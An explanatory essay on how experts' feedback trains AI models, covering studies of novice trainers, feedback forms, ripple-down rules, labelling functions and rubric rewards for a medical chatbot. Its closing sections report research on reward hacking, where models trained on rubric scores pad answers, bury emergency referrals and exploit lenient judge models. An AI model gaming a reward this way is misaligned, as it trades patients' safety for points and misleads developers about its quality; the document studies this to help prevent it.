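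A physician rating a chatbot could easily make the dog trainers' mistake and score each answer relative to recent ones. After a week of answers that ignore the heart, the physician might give 6 out of 7 to the first answer that mentions it, even if only in the last line. Months later, when most answers open with a warning about the heart, the physician might give the same answer a 3. If the developer pools the two batches, the model learns from both scores as though they used the same scale. Asking physicians to compare answers instead of scoring them avoids some of this inconsistency.

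### Fixing one case and breaking another

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a small wheeled robot with COACH and TAMER. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat them.

The researchers built a scenario that produced this forgetting every time. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

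For example, suppose the rapid rewards had led TAMER to predict a reward of 10 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying still would then lower that estimate. If it fell below 4, TAMER would favor moving forward, even though the trainer had just praised staying still. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes staying still more likely. The trainer in these robot tests co-wrote the paper and knew how both methods worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a newcomer would have done.

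As with TAMER, correcting a language model on some cases can change its answers to others, although the two learn from feedback differently. This happens in a language model because the same parameters produce every answer. After seeing the model miss a heart attack, a physician might write fifty replies that send people with chest pain to hospital. Training on them could fix that failure but also make the model send people to hospital for a muscle they strained at the gym. The physician would not see the new mistake while looking at chest pain that turned out to be serious. It would show up only if someone reran cases the model had previously handled well.

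### Teaching and testing with examples that are too alike

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), Hong, Lee and colleagues asked 100 online workers to teach a phone to tell apart three similar household objects, such as three jars of spice. Each worker took 30 photos of each object to train a model, tested it on 15 new photos, and then trained and tested a second model. The researchers asked for a model that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and offered a bonus for robustness.

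Twenty-three people did not vary their training photos. One explained that the pictures needed to be consistent "so they looked similar". Another 47 varied the photos of one or two objects but not of all three. A classifier can use anything in the photos that separates the labels, including the background. If curry always appears on a dark stove and the other spices never do, the classifier can identify curry by the stove instead of the jar. One participant suspected that the model had mixed up curry and cumin because the black stove behind the curry resembled the cumin's black cap. Others assumed that the model would read the words on the packaging.

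Many people made the mistake of testing their models on photos with too little variety. Thirty did not vary their test photos at all, and overall the test photos were less varied than the training photos. Such a test mostly checks whether the model can recognise the pictures it has just learned from. Twenty-two people said they would change nothing in the second round, and their models had an average F-score of 0.98 on their own tests. (The F-score combines the share of a model's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Some of these models may have been good, but an easy test would have produced the same score.

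Across all participants, the F-score barely changed, from 0.746 in the first round to 0.749 in the second. Because participants each set their own test, these scores don't show whether the models improved. The only significant change in how people taught was that fewer varied the background in the second round. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were trying to match their training photos to their test photos.

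People can also make examples too alike by cleaning them up. In *Understanding Interactive and Explainable Feedback for Supporting Non-Experts with Data Preparation* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2020), 31 people with little or no machine-learning background improved a set of photos for teaching a model to recognize three dog breeds. They tended to delete any picture that also showed a person or another dog, and to add clear, frontal portraits of a single dog. Accuracy rose by about 35% on pictures drawn at random from each person's own collection, but by only 16 to 19% on 15 pictures the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Deleting a confusing photo removes it from the test data as well as the training data, so the first figure makes the model look better than it is.

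A physician would make the same mistake by writing ideal replies only for middle-aged men with textbook chest pain, then testing the model on another such patient. The model might pass that test and still respond badly to a woman who writes that her jaw aches and she feels sick.

### Chatbots and automated tools

People who use chatbots give little feedback, and much of it is hard to learn from. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback. Comments were often as brief as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". A developer cannot tell from "wrong" whether the answer contained a false statement, left something out or misread the question.

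Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and grouped the obstacles to good feedback under common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Medical training should help a physician verify an answer about chest pain, but it doesn't obviously help with the other three. The researchers then built an interface with six features to help users give feedback. Twenty people who tried it gave more frequent and more useful feedback than they did in ordinary ChatGPT. The study compared the feedback itself, so we don't yet know whether training on it would produce a better model.

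Automated model-building tools choose and tune the model, but someone still has to specify what it should aim for. Before testing their own tool, Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, asked 16 novices to fill in the information that an existing tool requires. None correctly named the evaluation metric, the number used to measure the model's success. For predicting house prices, the tool needed the technical term "RMSE", a measure of how far predictions fall from the true prices. One novice instead wrote of "a difference of how close it is to an expected average", which is muddled but not far from the idea.

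Starkova and Howley's tool instead has people enter test cases before it builds a model. A farmer enters the soil and fertiliser for a crop and the expected yield, and later sees the model's prediction beside that figure. Earlier research with about 100 non-experts found that they relied too heavily on accuracy to measure success, and that their main idea for improving a model was to add more data. Concrete cases give non-experts something they can judge for themselves. Participants said they felt confident using the new tool, but Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat confidence as evidence of a good model.

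### How much a trainer needs to know about AI

Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether novices could borrow experts' teaching habits without first learning how the algorithm worked. They watched six people with at least a year's experience of teaching models interactively build one that picked out articles about film and television from 90,000 documents. Most searched for obvious examples first, and several then drew articles at random to find varied counterexamples. Next they labelled articles the model was unsure about and looked for ones it would get wrong. When the model wrongly accepted a White House press release, an expert might add a list of political words to show why it did not belong. All six said that checking the model on unseen articles was important, but only one did so in the 35 minutes available.

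The researchers turned these habits into on-screen prompts, such as a reminder to check ten unseen predictions after every 50 labels. They then gave 24 novices about 15 minutes of training videos and a quiz, followed by 45 minutes to build a model that found travel articles. The median F-score was 0.24 for novices who received the prompts and 0.22 for those who did not, compared with 0.29 for three experts who did the same task without prompts.

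Wall and colleagues concluded that the novices' models were comparable to the experts'. That is fair, but all three scores are low, and three experts are too few for a firm comparison. The study did not show that the prompts improved the models. If the prompts had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between the two novice groups would still occur about a third of the time. Novices with prompts reported less mental effort, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

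Kim and colleagues' dog-breed study also tested whether it helps to show trainers more about the model. One group saw which photos the model had misclassified and how confident it was. A second saw explanations, including a map of the parts of a photo that influenced a similar model. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Accuracy improved in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly, but each had only seven or eight people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. People who saw explanations gave significantly better answers afterwards about what data a model needs, but their models were not measurably better.

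The extra information also led to a new mistake. Of the 15 people who saw the misclassified photos outlined in red, eight deleted them almost immediately without asking why the model had got them wrong. A photo can be misclassified because it is badly labelled or because the model needs more examples like it.

Trainers need to know what the system will do with each thing they give it. The developer can explain that in a page and can take on the technical checks. General familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough, since eight of the 23 people in Hong and colleagues' study who did not vary their photos said they had a broad understanding of machine learning. But none of this suggests that a physician has to learn Q-learning or know what RMSE stands for.

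### A short briefing for trainers

Sophie's trainers used reward as guidance even though their instructions described it as feedback, so a briefing should give people somewhere else to put their hints and encouragement. For physicians who rate a chatbot's answers and write examples for it, the briefing could read as follows:

- Rate the answer in front of you, and don't give extra credit for effort or improvement. The system will produce more of whatever you rate highly. Put advice and encouragement in the comments.
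- If you can think of a way to earn a high score without helping the patient, tell us before training starts.
- Use the same standard on the last day as on the first. We will sometimes show you an old answer again to check.
- Make your examples as varied as your patients, and keep the messy ones. If you write about chest pain that needs an ambulance, write about chest pain that doesn't.
- When you correct a mistake, add a similar case in which the model's original advice would have been right. We will rerun the cases it already handled well.
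- Write your test questions before your examples, and never use them for teaching. Include some that you expect the model to get wrong.

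## Choosing the form in which experts give feedback

A briefing can ask physicians to put their advice in the comments, but this helps only if the developer can use them. A physician who objects to the friendly antacid answer could also choose a better answer, highlight the sentence that recommends an antacid, rewrite the reply, or state a general rule that chest tightness on exertion needs urgent care. A reward model can learn directly from her choice between two answers. The developer has to convert the other kinds of feedback first, and each conversion loses some of what the physician knew.

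### Turning feedback into a change to the model

Chen and colleagues classify these conversions by the kind of feedback and the kind of change. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about the field, and observation-level feedback is about particular cases. The table pairs each with a change to the dataset, the loss function or the parameters, using examples from their survey.

| | Change the dataset | Change the loss function | Change the parameters |
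|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level feedback | Use an expert's rule, such as one about everybody under 18, to label records that have no labels | Penalise the model for relying on a factor that the expert considers unimportant | Let the expert edit the weights of a simple model |
| Observation-level feedback | Ask the expert to label cases the model is unsure about | Make some mistakes cost more than others, with costs the expert sets case by case | Add a feature, suggested by the expert, that separates cases the model confuses |

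Chen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts whether people will reoffend. If the lawyer says the data include too few people from a minority group, the developer can collect more records or, if that costs too much, give the existing ones more weight. If the lawyer objects that one factor usually matters little, the developer can generate data in which that factor is unrelated to the outcome, or penalise the model for responding to it. But the lawyer may have only "a general sense of what the model should not do". The developer then has to get more specific feedback, for instance by asking whether the model should treat two particular people alike and inferring a rule from many such answers.

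The way the developer asks also limits the feedback an expert can give. An open question lets the expert raise a problem nobody had thought of, though the answer may not imply any particular change to the model. A forced choice always gives the developer a usable answer, but the expert can only choose among the options offered.

For a language model, most feedback ends up as a change to the dataset. The developer turns it into example answers or preference pairs.

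### What survives the conversion

Preference comparisons need the least conversion into training data. But they don't record why the expert chose one answer, or what both answers left out. If both answers recommend antacids and neither mentions the heart, the physician still has to reward one of them.

Comparisons also accumulate slowly, since each adds only one pair. To speed this up, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people sort video clips of a simulated hopping robot into two groups and choose the better group, which produces many pairs at once. Given 21 minutes with each method, ten users gave 86.7% more preferences this way than by comparing two clips at a time. Their error rate was also lower (10.8% against 12.8%), but they found the method harder to use, and some called it more mentally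 demanding.

All ten users worked with reinforcement learning, and they could see at a glance whether a robot had fallen over. A physician would need much more effort to sort a dozen long medical answers. The extra pairs may also be less useful than they appear. In a simulation with the number of preferences held constant, robots trained on group comparisons chosen by the algorithm performed worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs. Group comparisons did better when the simulated user chose the groups.

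A written comment preserves the reason for an objection. To train on it, the developer can give the comment and the original answer to a language model, ask for a revised answer, and record the revision as better than the original. If a physician comments, "This overlooks the heart," the model turns that into an entire reply that the physician did not write. The developer would record the revision as better even if it mentioned the heart only in its last line, so how much the training data reflects the comment depends on how well the language model carries it out.

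An expert can mark the output to show the language model which sentence or button a comment refers to. This works well for a wrong dose but badly for a missing warning, because there is nothing on the page to mark.

When an expert corrects an answer directly, the developer can pair the corrected version with the original or train the model to reproduce the correction. The expert can add something the model would hardly ever produce, which isn't possible when choosing between two of the model's own answers. However, the developer cannot tell from a correction which changes mattered. If a physician adds a warning about the heart and also cuts a rambling paragraph, the reward model may learn to prefer short answers as well as warnings.

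### Apple's study of 21 designers

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) compared four of these forms in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, an Apple study first released in 2025. In the study, 21 professional designers with 2 to more than 30 years of experience gave feedback on web pages that an AI model had produced.

The researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available code-writing model, generate 32 pages for each of about 200 written descriptions. An automatic scorer, UIClip, then picked the best eight of each 32, so that designers would not spend their time on obvious failures. Each designer used four interfaces in random order, for 10.5 minutes each:

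- In ranking, the designer chose the better of two pages shown side by side.
- In commenting, the designer typed a list of criticisms of one page.
- In sketching, the designer drew boxes or points on a page and attached a comment to each.
- In revising, the designer edited the page in a design program and uploaded the improved version.

Wu and colleagues converted all four kinds of feedback into preference pairs. They used the rankings as they were. For comments, a language model rewrote the page's code to address the criticisms, and the researchers labelled the new page as better than the old one. They treated sketches the same way, but also gave the language model the piece of code that each box overlapped most. For revisions, they paired an image of the edited page with an image of the original.

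Ranking was by far the fastest form of feedback, and designers ranked 1,063 pairs at 4.8 a minute. They commented on 152 pages and sketched on 181, but revised only 64, at an average of 3.45 minutes each. Sketching was faster than commenting because designers could point at a button instead of describing it, and the comments they wrote with sketches averaged 42 characters instead of 87. With sketches, designers made specific requests, such as making some text larger. Comments alone were more often general complaints, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", which are much harder for a language model to act on.

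Six researchers from the team, all specialists in human–computer interaction, then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which page the designer's feedback had favoured. They agreed with the designers on 49.2% of the pairs from rankings, 57.3% from comments, 63.6% from sketches and 76.1% from revisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The low figure for ranking may reflect how similar the pages were rather than careless ranking by designers, since both pages in a ranking came from the same model and had passed the same filter. In the other pairs, one page was a deliberate attempt to improve the other, which should make the better one easier to spot. The judges also made only 695 choices in all, or about 174 for each form if the researchers divided them evenly, so the gap between comments and sketches could easily be due to chance.

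The researchers next trained one reward model on each kind of feedback. They added pairs that UIClip had labelled so that the training data also included poor pages. They used the reward models to score about 400,000 newly generated pages, then trained the code-writing model to favour the highest-scoring page for each description over a random alternative.

The same six judges compared the resulting models' pages in 405 blind trials. The model trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original model. Training on comments brought no clear improvement. The model trained on rankings came last, behind even the original model, although it was trained on nearly six times as many designer-labelled pairs as the sketch model.

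The reward model built from 181 sketches also improved two other models, including the newer Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred the improved Qwen3-Coder's pages to those of GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers trained only Qwen models, so models from other families might benefit less.

A more serious limitation is that the judges were members of the research team. They could not see which model had made a page, but they may have shared ideas about good design that an outside panel would not. Their judgments produced the agreement rates and the final verdicts, so a peculiarity in their taste would affect both. They looked only at still images, which reveal little about whether a page is easy to use. The designers worked for about an hour on machine-made pages, not on their own projects.

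Wu and colleagues attribute the results partly to how designers normally work. The participants estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like revising and only 9% on tasks like ranking. If that explanation is right, the best form of feedback will vary by profession. A lawyer who marks up contracts all day might give feedback fastest through tracked changes.

### How much an hour of feedback is worth

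A developer who pays experts by the hour needs to weigh speed against reliability. Wu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate, although the arithmetic here is not theirs. Suppose that a form's agreement rate, $p$, is the probability that a pair from it has the right label. The information in one pair, measured in bits, is then

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The binary entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the label remains, so a label carries $1 - H(p)$ bits, ranging from zero for a coin toss to one for a label that is always right. For revisions, $H(0.761)$ is about 0.793, so each pair carries 0.207 bits. At 3.45 minutes per revision, a designer makes 17.4 revisions in an hour, which provide about 3.6 bits in total.

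| Form | Pairs per hour | Agreement with judges | Bits per pair | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 288 | 49.2% | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Comments | 41 | 57.3% | 0.015 | 0.6 |
| Sketches | 49 | 63.6% | 0.054 | 2.7 |
| Revisions | 17 | 76.1% | 0.207 | 3.6 |

Even the 0.05 bits for rankings is a generous estimate, because it comes from an agreement rate that is indistinguishable from chance. But at 288 an hour, rankings are fast enough that they would match revisions if just 57% of them were right. They might well reach that accuracy on a task where the differences between outputs are clearer.

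Sketches produced the best model, even though revisions ranked highest on this measure. One reason is that the judges make mistakes too, so the rate at which they agree with the labels is not the labels' accuracy. If, within each form, the judges and the labels are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 63.6% implies that 76% of the sketch labels are right, and a rate of 76.1% implies that 86% of the revision labels are. Sketches would then yield about 10 bits an hour and revisions about 7, which reverses their order.

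The calculation also accounts only for which page is better, but a reward model has to learn why, and 181 pages probably contain more kinds of fault than 64. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger number of sketches mattered more than the better quality of the revisions. Each pair of models was compared in only about 27 trials, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

### Rules that experts maintain themselves

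An expert can settle thousands of cases with one rule, but the builders of expert systems found large sets of rules hard to maintain. Ripple-down rules, a method that researchers in Sydney developed around 1990, let the expert add rules one at a time during ordinary work.

Suppose a laboratory system adds the comment "suggests an underactive thyroid" whenever the hormone TSH is high. A pathologist sees this comment on the report of a patient already taking thyroid medication, and wants it to suggest reviewing the dose instead. The system shows her the case that prompted the rule, and she picks out a difference between the two patients, here the medication. The system then stores her new comment as an exception to the old rule. It considers the exception only for patients to whom the old rule applies, so all other patients' reports stay the same, whereas correcting a language model may also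 change its output for other patients.

The best-known early system, PEIRS, interpreted chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules without programming, all but 200 of them while the system was in daily use. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked them. Its use ended because the hospital's new information system could not exchange cases with it.

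Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the PEIRS group helped to found, later sold the method to laboratories. Pathologists using it typically take a minute or two to add a rule, because they have already noticed what is wrong with the report and only need to select the feature that shows it. In one set of 3,000 rules, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. Compton, Peters and Edwards, in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules*, describe a laboratory that added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted six million cases. These figures come from people close to the company, in which Paul Compton has disclosed a small shareholding. They show that experts kept using the method, but not that its comments were more accurate than a trained model's.

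A project at IBM compared ripple-down rules with two statistical learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All three performed similarly on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

These rules need inputs that a computer can reliably pick out, such as the columns of numbers in a laboratory report. But the man with the tight chest writes a paragraph of ordinary language, and he could describe the same symptom in many ways.

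### Rules as a source of training labels

One way round this is to use experts' rules to label examples, then train a model that can go beyond the rules. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does this. Users write labelling functions, small programs that each label an example or abstain. One function might label a message urgent if it mentions both the chest and climbing stairs. Another might look for the names of heart drugs. The functions can be wrong, and they often contradict one another.

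Snorkel estimates how accurate each function is without knowing any of the right answers, by looking at how often the functions agree. Take three functions that give yes-or-no labels and make their mistakes independently. If function $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, then for any two of them

$$P(\text{agree}) - P(\text{disagree}) = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so function 1 is right 90% of the time, if it does better than chance. The same method gives 80% for function 2 and 70% for function 3.

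These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. If function 1 labels a message urgent and the other two label it not urgent, a majority vote would label it not urgent. Weighting the votes by accuracy, and assuming that half of all messages are urgent, gives a 49% probability that this one is urgent. Snorkel passes that probability to the final model instead of a firm label. Its actual procedure fits a statistical model to all the functions together and checks for functions that tend to make the same mistakes, since these would otherwise seem more reliable than they are. Weighting the functions improved the final model in all six of Ratner and colleagues' tests, by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

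Ratner and colleagues also tested whether newcomers could use the system. They invited 15 researchers, mostly from biomedical fields, to a workshop and asked them to write functions that recognised mentions of married couples in news articles. One declined, and the other 14 had about seven hours, including instruction and 2.5 hours for writing. For comparison, the team trained models on as many hand labels as an online worker could produce in seven hours, at ten seconds each. The average F-score was 30.4 out of 100 with labelling functions and 20.9 with hand labels. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and eight of them matched or beat the hand-labelled models.

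All the participants could program in Python, which most physicians and lawyers cannot do. They were also working outside their own field, since recognising a married couple takes no biomedical training. The study shows that writing rules can be a better use of a day than labelling by hand, but it did not test whether experts' professional knowledge helps them write good rules.

Language models have since taken over much of the programming. In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model writes the rules from examples and experts' feedback. Experts can review and correct the rules, and the system tests each change on held-out data. The finished rules run without the language model, so an expert can see exactly why a case received its label. *DALL* (2026) also uses language models to refine labelling functions. People oversee the result because, according to the paper, fully automatic labels are often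 unreliable. Part of its evidence concerns GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the problem is probably smaller now.

*Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) replaces Snorkel's statistics with a model that proposes labels and a language model that accepts or rejects each one in context. People still prepared the examples for the final test. Labelling functions remain useful where no single source of evidence is good enough. *SALUS* (2026) uses them to find mistakes in the answer keys of database benchmarks, which are too large for experts to check in full.

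### Helping the developer understand the field

When the developer writes the rules or chooses the data, the expert must first share their knowledge with the developer. In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021), one data scientist said that an expert could spare about an hour a week. Another, who worked on legal texts, found that lawyers' explanations required too much background knowledge. This data scientist instead asked the lawyers to change a text as little as possible until its label changed, then discussed why with them. In the antacid example, changing "when I climb the stairs" to "after a spicy meal" makes the advice much more reasonable, which shows a developer with no medical training that exertion is the detail to look for.

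Park and colleagues built a tool, Ziva, around such exercises. It selects a few varied examples, which the expert sorts by topic. The expert then justifies each example's label, and can do this by highlighting the important words, making a minimal edit that changes the label, or shortening the text to what matters. In two other versions, the expert connects words with the topics from the sorting exercise.

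The researchers tested Ziva on restaurant reviews, with ordinary people standing in for experts. In a small laboratory study, highlighting took 39 seconds per review and minimal edits took 107. Among 88 online workers, those who highlighted words reported significantly more stress than those who made minimal edits. The difference in mental demand was not significant, although Park and colleagues' discussion suggests that it was. Seven data scientists ranked plain highlighting as the least useful of the five methods. They preferred the version in which people marked the topic and its description separately, for example "cake" as the food and "moist" as what made it tasty.

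Ten examples were far too few to train a useful model. A simple model built from the highlighted words identified 89% of positive reviews but only 3% of negative ones, and one built from the minimal edits identified less than 8% of either. The exercises are better suited to teaching the developer what to look for, and they may save some of that hour a week.

### Which form suits which task

Comparisons suit work in which experts can recognise the better output but cannot easily explain why, especially when outputs are short and clearly different. Noisy comparisons can still be worth buying, but not if experts' choices are nearly random. A developer can check for this by asking several experts to judge the same few hundred pairs before ordering thousands more.

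A mark with a short comment is usually enough for a fault in a particular place, such as a wrong dose or a badly placed button. The designers took a little over a minute to mark up a page, about a third of the time they needed to revise one. A correction is worth the extra time when the problem is easier to fix than to describe, or when the model almost never produces a good version itself. If something is missing from the answer, the expert needs to write a comment or add it.

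Rules are worth writing when the same judgement recurs in many cases and the expert can state it. For example, a physician can state once that chest tightness on exertion needs urgent care, instead of correcting hundreds of replies. Someone still has to look for cases where the rule is wrong. When the model writes free text, the developer will usually turn the rule into a rubric criterion.

When experts give comments or marks, a language model writes the improved version, so the experts should review a sample of these versions before the developer trains on them. The physician who wrote "This overlooks the heart" could tell in seconds whether the new reply opens with a warning or still begins by suggesting antacids.

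## Writing rubrics that can be used as a training target

When a physician turns her rule about chest tightness into a rubric criterion, that criterion becomes part of a scoring formula. A judge model will apply it to thousands of answers she never reads, and the model in training will get better at whatever earns points. A checklist that works well for her colleagues can fail as a training target because it relies on them knowing which items they must never sacrifice for others.

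### From a standard to a reward

A criterion has to name something that an answer either contains or lacks, so that a judge model can check it reliably. "Tells the man to call an ambulance now" meets this requirement, while "take chest symptoms seriously" is too vague, even though any physician would accept it as a standard. The physician weights each criterion by how much it matters, and a program combines the weights and the judge model's verdicts into a reward.

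Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, described the version that much later work builds on. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge model marks the answer as meeting it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a rubric with 20 criteria counts no more than one with seven. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earned the weight by avoiding the mistake. Other developers give mistakes negative weights, which lower the reward.

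In these experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. So a criterion has no effect if all 16 answers meet it or all 16 miss it.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single rating from 1 to 10. The best model's judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the formula. Most developers still add up separate verdicts, which show where each point came from.

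### Trading the referral for minor advice

A professional reads a checklist as conditions that must all hold, so a reply that leaves out the emergency referral is bad whatever else it contains. During training, however, each criterion the reply meets adds separately to the reward, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model to raise the total. The model can therefore make up for a missing referral by meeting other criteria.

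Suppose the physician gives a weight of 10 to the emergency referral and 3 to each of six minor items, such as suggesting that the man note when the tightness comes on. The total is 28. Answer A contains the referral and two minor items. Answer B contains all six minor items but leaves out the referral.

| | Referral | A's two minor items | Other four minor items | Score, items paid separately | Score, items grouped |
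|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16/28 | 16/28 |
| Answer B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18/28 | 12/28 |

When each item is scored separately, B scores higher than A. If GRPO compared only these two answers, it would make answers like B more likely, although no physician would send one. The last column shows the scores if the referral and A's two items form one group, the other four items form another, and an answer earns a group's points only by meeting every item in it. A still scores 16, but B earns nothing from the first group and falls to 12.

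The choice of groups affects the scores. If the physician had put the referral with the four items that A lacks, both answers would score 6/28. The referral should therefore share a group only with items it would be incomplete without, such as telling the man not to drive himself. Physicians may disagree about which items those are.

She could instead raise the referral's weight above 12, which is just enough to put A ahead. But each further minor item that B could add would raise the weight she needs. *CARE* (2026) uses a veto, which multiplies the whole reward by zero if the answer breaks any of a set of hard constraints:

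$$r_{\text{veto}}(x,y) = r(x,y) \prod_{i \in \text{hard}} c_i(x,y)$$

If the referral were a hard constraint, B would score zero. This works badly if the model rarely gives the referral, because all the answers in a group would then score zero and GRPO would have no training signal.

### What the weighted sum does to a medical model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a real model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with the weighted sum as its reward. They then scored its answers to HealthBench questions for rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, held out from training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

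Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer without altering its meaning. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

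They then retrained the model with different rewards, to find out which change would prevent the damage.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
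| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, although it would have put A ahead in the example above. Shorter answers barely helped. A larger penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness, but only by stopping the model from learning. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss.

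The last row adds a failure clause to each group, a sentence naming an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's points. This gave the highest coverage in the table, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Points still add up across groups, so adding material can still raise the score. After this training, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. The appropriateness comparison also makes the untrained model look better than it was, because its cautious answers missed most of the content in the detailed criteria.

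The damage depends on the field. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers could not explain the rise.

Using a rubric to choose example answers may be safer than using it as a reward. The same researchers fine-tuned the model on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, but scores on a medical exam and a science exam each fell by more than five points. The quality of those particular answers may explain much of the gain, and *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a similar approach. Fine-tuning on 9,000 rubric-guided answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions improved the model on those questions but led to no lasting progress on 2,000 others.

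### Points for things the answer does not say

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge model applies the criteria incorrectly. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

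Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge starts crediting criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the points this judge newly credited were for things that were not in the model's answers. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

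Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false credits into three types of error. The examples here apply them to the man with the tight chest:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole (36%). The criterion asks the answer to tell him to call an ambulance and not to drive, and the answer mentions only the ambulance.
- The judge credits something the answer only implies (35%). The answer lists the signs of a heart attack but never tells him to do anything about them.
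- The judge accepts something merely similar (29%). The criterion asks for emergency care now, and the answer suggests seeing a doctor soon.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer of these errors but doesn't eliminate them, so the criteria must also be worded to help prevent them. For instance, splitting the first criterion in two keeps the judge from mistaking one part of it for the whole.

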